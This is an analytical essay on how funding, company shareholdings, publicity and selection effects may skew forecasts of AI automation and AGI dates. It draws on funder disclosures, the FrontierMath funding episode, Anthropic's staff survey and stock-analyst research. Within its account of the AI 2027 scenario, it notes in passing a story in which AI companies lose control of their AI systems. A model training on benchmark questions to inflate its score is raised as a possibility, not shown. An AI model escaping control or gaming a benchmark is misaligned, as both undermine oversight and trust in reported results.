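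The authorities would have had a much weaker case against Saniger if he had promised, and believed, that AI would complete every purchase by 2027. An executive can get into legal trouble for falsely claiming that AI already does most of an accountant's work, but he runs little legal risk in predicting that it will do so by 2028, as long as he believes the prediction. If it proves wrong, he can offer a later date.

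## Grant funding, publicity and independent forecasters

Many of the dates people quote come from non-profits such as AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project, which do not sell automation. But they depend on donors, and donors who care about AI may prefer one answer to another. They also compete for attention, because a forecast that nobody reads is unlikely to attract grants or influence governments.

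### Who pays them

Two donors appear repeatedly. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* gives dates and amounts, while METR, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts each describe their funding in a few sentences. The amount given below for the Forecasting Research Institute comes from Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Forecasting Research Institute*. The example of the institute's disclosure comes from a study of AI's economic effects by Karger and Kuusela (2026).

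| Organisation | Main funders | Income from AI companies | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors (list from about 2023) | Past support from Fathom Computing, a developer of AI hardware | Names funders, without amounts |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Contracts or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Lists donations of $70,000 or more; may omit contracts under $30,000; promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with industry |
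| METR | The Audacious Project, foundations, pooled funds, individuals | No money, but a large amount of free model use | Has a conflict-of-interest policy; discloses unresolved conflicts in its assessments of companies |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy ($10.08 million over three years, awarded February 2025) | Unclear; it advises some AI companies | Karger and Kuusela name Open Philanthropy as their funder |
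| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, one major individual donor | None listed | Doesn't name the major donor |

Epoch AI discloses the most about its funding, and it depends heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96% of the total from donations listed with an amount. Epoch AI gives no amounts for its contracts with AI companies, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI pays it. It also invests part of its funds in chip and AI shares because it expects them to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible for a charity, but it means Epoch AI gains if AI advances quickly.

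METR's rules on donations have become stricter. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time it accepted donations from some employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts totalled less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It still relies on those companies for free use of their models, and a company that disliked its results could withdraw that access.

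The table leaves out the donors' own investments. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports Epoch AI and METR. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that it takes no money from AI companies even though its donors have invested in one. A donor who still holds such shares gains when investors expect automation soon, but may lose money if the research he funds leads to strict regulation.

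### A funder with forecasts of its own

Open Philanthropy has paid for other people's forecasts, produced forecasts itself and used them to decide on grants. Its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records funding of $1.071 million over two years for the panel of experts whose median date for AGI was 2050. According to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind*, Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Hypermind $121,124 to run a tournament on AI progress with Metaculus. Ajeya Cotra wrote her report on biological anchors while working at Open Philanthropy.

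Critics suspect that this kind of funding encourages early and alarming dates. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe has more reason to act if the catastrophe is close, so researchers who want its next grant might adjust their questions or analysis until the date comes out early. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, argues in a reply published by AI Impacts that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little to gain from pleasing anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it for the donor.

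AI Impacts said in its own appeal for donations that it was "not fully funded through 2023", which is hard to reconcile with the point about ease of funding, though money for a famous survey may be easier to raise than money for salaries. The payments are better evidence, because they make it harder for enthusiasts to dominate the sample. Keeping the survey's questions stable also leaves little room to slant them further at each grant renewal. And in 2022 Grace sent invitations under various names and logos, including Oxford's, AI Impacts' and none at all. Response rates were 8 or 9% for every logo, so recognising the organisation doesn't seem to have attracted a particular kind of respondent, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

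Her reply deals with researchers who bend results on purpose, but donors can influence which forecasts the public hears without anyone doing that. If a foundation supports only people who already expect powerful AI soon, the published dates will be early on average even if each of them is honest. AI Impacts has close ties to people with strong views. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* records a grant of $364,893 in June 2022 under the heading of risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

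The forecasts that Open Philanthropy has paid for don't fit well with the suspicion that it favors early dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Epoch AI already got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy when Ege Erdil, later a founder of Mechanize, put the automation of remote jobs about 40 years away. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its report on a tournament about existential risk, in which superforecasters were far less worried than specialists.

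### The charge that the funder's dates were too late

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, accused the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, of the opposite error. He said it had reached late dates by bad reasoning, promoted them, and used them to decide who got money. His main example was Cotra's median of about 2050. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like those in her report and in another that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. MIRI was an applicant, so he has a stake in this too.

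He said he would change his mind if someone showed him that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who forecast earlier dates had controlled substantial sums or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such dates. Evidence that the organisation tolerated dissent wouldn't count, because he thinks an institution can let people argue freely and still ignore them when it hands out money.

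One person who knew the organisation replied that many of its staff expected powerful AI in less than 30 years, and that most of its AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than those Yudkowsky attributed to it. Others who knew the organisation pointed to Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI could take off. The report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but a colleague who had worked on it confirmed that the model and the basic argument existed by December 2021.

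A grant-maker can reasonably plan for an early date that it thinks unlikely. Suppose a research project is worth $100 million if powerful AI arrives within 20 years and nothing otherwise, while a rival project is worth $20 million in any case. At a 10% chance of early arrival, the first project is worth $10 million on average, so the rival gets the grant. At 40%, the first project wins. But it also wins at 10% if its value in the early scenario is $300 million, and according to the replies, many staff thought money could achieve most in early scenarios. Cotra's late median therefore doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy neglected early dates. It would still have reduced spending on early scenarios unless the extra effectiveness made up for the lower probability.

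Another reply was that nearly everyone else had been slower to see what was coming. Cotra's report predicted a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. Superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. Yudkowsky answered that forecasters may have sensed which kind of disagreement the foundation preferred. He noted that its contest for essays challenging its views on AI had given all the prize money to arguments for later dates or lower risk. His point about the contest is fair, but it probably doesn't explain the superforecasters' error. They were wrong by a factor of ten or more about something anybody could soon check, and the foundation they were supposedly trying to please had published a much better figure.

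Yudkowsky is right that Open Philanthropy's best-known date now looks too late. It is less clear whether that date influenced its grants, because the evidence is mainly insiders' memories. There may also have been a motive for late dates unrelated to grants. Someone who attended a private talk in 2018 remembered two people close to the foundation taking early dates seriously but insisting on secrecy, because they feared that talk of powerful AI would draw more companies into building it. If others felt the same, the dates the public heard in those years were later than the ones people believed.

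### Late disclosure at Epoch AI

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, tests how well AI systems reason. OpenAI paid for its development. AINews' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* reports that Epoch AI revealed the funding only on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI was presenting its model o3, partly by citing the model's FrontierMath score. Some mathematicians who had written problems complained that nobody had told them about the funding.

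*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitting that the institute had "made a mistake". He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch, but that the institute should have insisted on telling its contributors. OpenAI had access to the benchmark problems, and only a "verbal agreement" kept it from using them to train its models.

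Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Besiroglu maintained that the test was still sound. But readers couldn't properly judge o3's score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see the questions. This matters for forecasters too, because a score inflated by training on the questions would make their trends steeper and their predicted dates earlier.

Epoch AI has since changed how it works. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* states that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set of problems. Epoch AI holds back 20 of the 50 problems so that it can compare a model's results on those and on the rest. This protects readers better than a promise does, because a model that had trained on the other problems would probably do worse on the 20. Epoch AI's current policy also commits it to disclosing such agreements, but sets no deadline, and the problem in 2024 was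 mainly the timing of disclosure.

### How the press picks a number

Publicity can make dates look earlier even when no forecaster has changed a word. Suppose that each forecaster in a group has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of naming a date within the next two years. The chance that at least one of n forecasters does so is

1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 10% for ten forecasters, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. A journalist who goes looking for the nearest date among three hundred people will almost always find a startling one. This is a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who gets reported and tells us nothing about what people in general believe. As the number of people with opinions about AI grows, the earliest date on offer tends to get earlier, even if the typical date stays put.

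Reporters covering the AI Impacts surveys can choose between forecasts in the same paper. The first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts. Its abstract gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years and a 50% chance that it would automate all jobs within 120 years. New Scientist reported in its headline that experts expected AI to beat us at everything by 2060, leaving out the probability and the later date for jobs.

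Writers can also choose whichever of the survey's figures for human extinction suits their article. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction in three slightly different ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. A writer who wanted to calm readers could instead use a 2023 experiment that AI Impacts cites, in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A 5% risk makes a better headline than 1 in several million, but it's unclear which way of asking gets closer to what people believe.

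### A year in the title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon lose control of the resulting AI systems. By the time it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The authors had picked 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year. Many readers took the title for the group's forecast, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining why they had picked 2027.

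A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be well before her median. She might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 46% spread thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, the first year by which her probabilities add up to more than half. She could honestly put 2027 on the cover of a report, but someone who read only the cover wouldn't know that she sees a 77% chance of that year ending without AGI.

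Yudkowsky thought that the title "AI 2027" would gain attention in 2025 but damage the authors' credibility in 2027, along with that of more cautious people. A member of the team replied that he had once preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like" himself, and that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected beforehand. Others defended the year, and one argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so in public, because others need to know and should be able to see if the prediction is wrong. That is a good argument for publishing a date, but it applies equally to a date with a probability attached. Without one, the title can be checked at the end of 2027 only as an unqualified prediction for that year, which the authors say they never made.

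*AI Futures Project* (2025), the group's funding application on Manifund, reports about a million visitors to the scenario's website and an article in the New York Times. By September 2025 the group had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The application doesn't show how much of this was due to the scenario's title. In it, the group told donors that it might write another ending with a later date, to make clear that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027.

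The year in the title of the group's second major publication, *AI 2040*, is a goal rather than a forecast. The group wants the United States and China to delay superintelligence until then, according to its fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*. Anyone who knows only the two titles might conclude that the group had moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

### What a promise sets in motion

Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how forecasts of this kind attract money. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) describes how a promise gradually turns into an obligation. Researchers announce that a technology will be able to do something important. Funders who find this plausible give them money and time, and expect progress in return. Competitors and governments hear of the promise and start programmes of their own to avoid being left behind if it comes true. By then,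 people in the field treat the promise as a requirement, and a laboratory that falls short has to explain why.

Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006), in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, call such expectations performative, which means that stating them helps to change what happens. Moore's law is an example. Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chip-makers treated this as a timetable and invested enough to meet it. An early date for full automation could likewise attract money for data centres and research, which would make the date more realistic. It can't have this effect if the main obstacle is one that money can't remove, such as the public's unwillingness to let machines judge court cases.

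A warning also attracts resources, but the people who respond to it may use them to prevent the predicted outcome. The AI Futures Project spends some of its donations on persuading governments to slow AI down. If it succeeds, AGI will arrive later than the group forecast. That delay wouldn't refute forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, but it would make them very hard to check.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that people one step removed from producing technical knowledge, such as managers and committed users, tend to be the most certain about it, because they see the results without the doubts. The people who produce the knowledge are less certain because they know its weak points, and so are people further away who distrust the whole enterprise. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle. If it holds for AI, the head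 of a company may sound more confident about a 2027 date than the engineers who would have to meet it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate and draw it towards extreme promises and threats, while researchers' actual concerns are broader and more ordinary. It analyses 4,260 responses to a survey of researchers who had published AI papers. When asked what one thing worried them most, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

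The 3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher may think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about fake news, which she sees every day. The result also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these categories come to about 12%. Not everyone in them fears extinction, and a few answers may fall into more than one category, but broader categories could have put worries about losing control of AI at the top of the list.

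The answers date from June and July 2024, so they predate every model of the past two years. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 who started the survey. The 4,260 answers they analysed make up 4.3% of those they had written to, the basis for AI Impacts' complaint that the rate was only 4%. They offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part. (AI Impacts runs a rival survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues criticise for asking researchers to predict things they can't know, so neither side is a neutral judge of the other.)

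The survey gives only mixed support to the idea that people further from the technology are more enthusiastic about it. Company researchers named hype as their main worry more often than university researchers did, 7% against 4%, which fits MacKenzie's account. But 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll, so on that question the people closest to the technology were more enthusiastic. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. They didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so their survey can't show whether the prominent voices give earlier dates than other researchers do. They also didn't measure how often the press quotes those voices.

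## How to test whether an interest has moved a date

Staff at AI companies tend to give early dates for automation, and many of them own shares that gain value when investors expect automation soon. The shares may explain the early dates, but staff also use new models before the public does, so they may know more. There may also be a selection effect, because someone who thinks machines will do most work by 2030 has a better reason to apply to an AI company than someone who thinks it will take a century.

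These explanations can all be true of the same person, and each predicts that company staff will give earlier dates than other people, so comparing the two groups' dates can't distinguish between the explanations. If the shares matter, an employee's date should move earlier when she receives them and later once she has sold them, and she should sound surer in front of investors than among friends. If she knows more, her forecasts for the coming year should come true more often than an outsider's, and outsiders who see the same evidence should move towards her date. If selection explains her early date, she should have expected early automation before she applied and should still expect it after she leaves, and equally enthusiastic people who own no shares should agree with her.

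Researchers have collected little evidence of this kind. Most studies compare groups at a single moment, though some of them contain details that help.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The largest comparison comes from Anthropic, which surveyed its own employees. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that over half of the employees think AI could do 80% or more of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. They also report that 91% of the employees and 39% of US adults think AI is likely to make a Nobel-level discovery in the same period. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees. On average, the employees thought AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared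 with 28% for US workers.

Anthropic had a stake in the result, which it published about five weeks before its shares began trading. So did its employees, nearly all 5,300 of whom are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. If the company had about as many employees in August, only a quarter of them answered, and sceptics may have been less keen to answer. But one answer among more than a thousand can't raise the share price, so nobody had much reason to lie. If the shares affected the answers, it was probably by affecting what people sincerely believed.

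The two groups differed much less about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with only 38% of US adults. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the groups should also disagree about what AI can do today. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that employees know more, because someone who has watched several models develop inside the company may have learned more about the speed of progress than about AI's current abilities.

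Some of the gap comes from the kind of work people do. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, points out that US workers more often have manual or service jobs, and that Anthropic's staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models. TecnoAndroid reports that US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, and that the regular AI users among them said 40%. So of the 47 percentage points between US workers and Anthropic's staff, five are associated with technical work and another seven with regular AI use. The other 35 could come from shares, knowledge or selection, or from Anthropic's jobs being unusually easy to automate.

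Experience with AI seems to raise expectations even in people with no stake in the company. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* describes another Anthropic survey, of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated more work to Claude expected it to take over a larger share in the coming year. Presumably few of them owned Anthropic stock. But people who already believe in AI may also delegate more to it. Ruling that out would require giving the tools to randomly chosen workers and asking for their forecasts before and after.

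US workers also have a stake in the answer. A clerk who thought AI could soon do 80% of her work would have to worry about her salary, so the average of 28% may partly reflect wishful thinking. The Claude users, for instance, were more worried about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own. Wishful thinking is less likely to affect answers to the Nobel question, since few people's jobs depend on it, and the gap there is still 52 points.

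Most of Anthropic's staff also expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, IT之家 reports, while most US workers expect it to stay at or below roughly 8%. An employee who wanted to promote the company would have had reason to withhold that forecast, given how much companies fear a public backlash. This is some evidence that the staff meant what they said.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the survey's authors, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI. If experience explains the gap, US workers in similar jobs should give about the same answers in early 2028 as Anthropic's staff gave in August 2026. Public opinion has moved slightly in that direction. NDTV reports that in September, 44% of 7,613 US adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, five points more than in August, but one month's change may mean very little.

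### The same question from outside the companies

Insiders' forecasts differ less from other people's in a survey that no AI company ran. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average, so respondents had more time to think than in any of the AI Impacts surveys.

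Respondents divided their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave it 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Company staff and policy researchers, whom Karger and colleagues pool as "AI experts", also considered it the least likely of the three. Within that pool, a quarter gave slow progress a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Membership of this group was therefore a weak predictor of the pace a respondent expected.

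The groups did differ on how rapid AI progress would affect the US economy. When Karger and colleagues asked them to assume such progress, the median economist predicted annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, the median superforecaster 4.0% and the median AI expert 5.3%. For the years to 2030, without any assumption about AI, every group's median forecast was between 2.4% and 2.5%.

Those figures contrast oddly with Anthropic's survey. According to IT之家, Anthropic's researchers calculated from people's answers that the median employee's beliefs implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median US adult's 5.4%. Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth rate directly and got less than half of that 5.4%. Members of the public have no shares to promote, so much of the difference between the two public estimates must come from the method. Anthropic's researchers used an economic model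 to turn answers about tasks into growth, and few people would have predicted such growth if asked outright.

However, the survey by Karger and colleagues is a weak test of the shares' influence. It includes only 27 company employees, some from firms that use leading models but don't build them, and most of its results combine their answers with those of staff at think tanks and research institutions. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. People at a leading AI company who will spend a working day on a questionnaire for $800 may not be typical of their colleagues.

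### Early dates without shares

If selection matters, people who choose to work on human-level AI should give earlier dates than other researchers, even when no AI company employs them. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed both groups in the summer of 2018, recruiting at two general AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at HLAI, a joint meeting on human-level AI in Prague. It received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from HLAI.

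The question concerned the share of paid human tasks that AI could do at least as well as a typical person. After allowing for profession, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that attendees of the Prague meeting gave earlier dates for all five versions of the question. The result is clear for four versions but only borderline for the easiest, AI that can do half of all tasks (p = 0.06). For a single system that can do 99% of tasks, the regression coefficient on the logarithm of the waiting time was −0.774. With natural logarithms, the Prague attendees' wait was therefore

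e^(−0.774) ≈ 0.46

times as long as other people's. Where a comparable researcher at ICML said 60 years, someone in Prague would have said about 28.

The same regression offers a crude test of the financial motive because it compares company founders, who have more to gain from an early date than academics do, with other professions. For AI that can do half of all tasks, academics predicted a wait about 1.6 times as long as founders did, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.25). For the 99% versions of the question, academics predicted slightly shorter waits than founders. The sample probably contained few founders, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, where someone attended a conference predicted their date better than whether they were a founder.

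Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) had skewed earlier surveys towards early dates. In Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey, 64% of the people invited from an AGI conference replied, compared with 31% of everyone invited, and the AGI group gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Walsh therefore asked 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts when machines would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and the median robotics expert by 2065. He put the same question to 548 readers of the news site The Conversation, whose median was 2039.

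In Walsh's survey, the people who knew more about AI gave later dates, but Anthropic found the reverse nine years afterwards. So expertise in AI doesn't push forecasts in a fixed direction. Walsh's readers weren't typical of the public, though. They found the survey at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten leading poker players. The article may have attracted people who were already impressed by AI and impressed them further.

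Experts can also have an interest in late dates. Walsh warns that AI research lost funding in the past when progress fell short of public expectations, and he recommends dampening those expectations. A researcher who remembers such a "winter" has good reason to sound cautious. The answer Walsh's readers gave no longer looks naive, because by December 2024 AI researchers had moved their own forecast to 2042, using a stricter definition than Walsh's.

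### Ninety-five old predictions

For some years, the best-known evidence on whether experts know more about when human-level AI will arrive was Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It analysed 95 predictions of the date and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. If that were right, we would have little reason to think that company staff give early dates because they know more.

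AI Impacts later noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data didn't include who was an expert. The spreadsheet had eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, such as from a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, "expert authority", was for experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and laypeople who relied on an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. Their comparison had 62 experts and 33 non-experts, exactly the numbers of predictions marked and unmarked in that column. Both accepted the correction.

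The mistake classed an AI researcher who argued from hardware trends as a layperson, and a journalist who quoted a professor as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. AI Impacts puts such duplicates at a little over a tenth of the data, so they were only part of the problem.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

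| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers' forecasts resemble those of futurists more than those of other AI researchers. Knowledge of the technology can't easily explain the difference between the two groups of researchers, since both have it. But AGI researchers, like futurists, have chosen a subject that attracts people who expect a great deal from it. However, with only 95 predictions split into four groups, a few people can noticeably change any group's percentages.

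Armstrong and Sotala also tested for a non-financial interest. The Maes-Garreau law, named by the writer Kevin Kelly, holds that people predict that a technology they long for will arrive in the last years of their own lives. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 80 would predict it in about 50 years, and a 60-year-old in about 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found no such pattern. The mix-up over experts doesn't affect this result, which depends only on people's ages.

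They refuted only the strict version of the law. Someone who hopes to see thinking machines could also choose a date well within her lifetime, and for a young person, nearly every proposed date falls in that range.

### What stock analysts show

Financial economists have studied a similar problem with much better data. A bank that helps a company sell its shares often also employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy them. An analyst who advises against buying a client's shares may lose her bank the client's business. But the bank also knows the client well, and the client may have chosen that bank because its people already thought highly of the company. So an analyst's enthusiasm for a client's shares, too, could come from a stake, knowledge or selection.

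In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that had recently listed. Shares that the underwriting bank's analysts recommended did worse afterwards than shares that independent analysts recommended. Better knowledge should have led to better picks, so it can't be the main explanation for the underwriters' recommendations. They also found that investors hadn't fully allowed for the bias.

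Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols (1998) found that analysts whose firms had underwritten a company's share offering gave it more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than independent analysts did, but generally not higher earnings forecasts. Analysts find out fairly soon whether an earnings forecast was right, but must wait much longer to find out about a growth forecast. If AI companies behave similarly, a chief executive's forecast of next quarter's revenue deserves more trust than his date for full automation.

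Separating the influence of a stake from sincere enthusiasm is harder, but Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2014) found a way to do it for stock analysts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*. A sincere enthusiast should be optimistic in everything she writes, whereas an analyst who serves an interest will recommend the shares to small investors but keep her earnings forecasts low, because managers like forecasts they can beat. They found plenty of analysts who followed the second pattern, especially where incentives conflicted. To apply their method to an AI company, we would compare what it tells investors, customers and legislators about the same capability in the same year. If it tells investors that AI will do an accountant's work unaided by 2028 but tells legislators that accountants will still have to check every figure then, sincere enthusiasm can't explain both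 statements.

Another test is to compare statements before and after a change in the rules. A 2003 settlement required large US banks to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that analysts with ties to a company were then no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to be negative. The closest case in AI is the April 2026 agreement that ended the link between OpenAI's technical progress and its payments to Microsoft. If that link influenced what the two companies said about AGI, their statements should have moved closer together since then.

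The comparison with finance has limits. Analysts make thousands of recommendations, several of them cover the same share at the same time, and the price shows who was right within a year or so, so Michaely and Womack could show which analysts were wrong. Full automation can happen only once and hasn't happened yet, so we can't tell from a gap between Anthropic's staff and the public which group is mistaken. The evidence from finance is good reason to expect bias from a conflict of interest, but we can't use it to work out how many years to add to an AI company's date.

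### How much to discount

Adding years is the wrong correction anyway. A stake affects how much we learn from a statement, which we can measure with the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that machines will be able to do all office work by 2028. A chief executive then says publicly that they will. Because his company gains so much from the claim, the reader thinks he would say so with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Her new estimate should be

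(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%.

Now suppose that the same words come from someone with less to gain, who would say them with a probability of 0.7 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. Then the estimate becomes

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28%.

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, for the chief executive's forecast and 3.5 for the other speaker's. The chief executive's forecast therefore supports the claim only very slightly, but a reader who lowers her estimate because he has a stake also makes a mistake.

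She would learn more if he didn't say "by 2028", because he nearly always promises early automation. The chance that he doesn't say it is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so his silence should lower her estimate from 10% to about 5%.

Agreement among people with the same stake is easy to overrate. Ten chief executives have the same incentives and read the same reports, so the tenth forecast adds almost nothing to the first nine. If the reader treated their forecasts as independent, each with the same ratio of 1.125, she would multiply her odds by 1.125^10 ≈ 3.2 and raise her estimate too far, to about 27%.

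Choosing the probabilities is difficult. The best guide is the speaker's record, especially how often he has announced things that then failed to happen. For the chief executive, precision hardly matters. Lowering his probability of making a false claim from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the estimate only from 11% to 14%. For the other speaker it matters a lot, since lowering hers from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the estimate from 28% to 44%. The records of people who seem trustworthy therefore deserve more time than those of people who plainly aren't.

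### Checking a single forecaster

A statement against the speaker's interest is good evidence, but first we have to work out what that interest is. A date decades away may suit a company that sells automation, as it probably did for Mechanize, so giving one is not necessarily candid. A warning of 12% unemployment is also ambiguous, because it is bad publicity for an AI company but implies that its product is extremely capable. A chief executive would be more convincing if he told investors, just before a share sale, that his product would take longer than his rivals claimed.

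When a forecaster changes jobs, we can compare her dates before and after. Other people's dates may also have moved over that period, so we need to subtract their change from hers. Suppose a researcher moves her date from 2045 to 2035 after joining an AI company, and similar researchers who stayed at universities move theirs from 2045 to 2038. Then at most three years of her ten-year shift are due to the new job, and those three may reflect what she learned there rather than her shares in the company.

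Departures are more informative, because people who leave keep most of what they know while their stake shrinks. In November 2023, while working at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do 99% of remote jobs within four years. He left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. A year after leaving, he gave 2028 as his median for AGI. His shares therefore can't explain the early date, though he now runs an organisation whose reputation depends on such dates.

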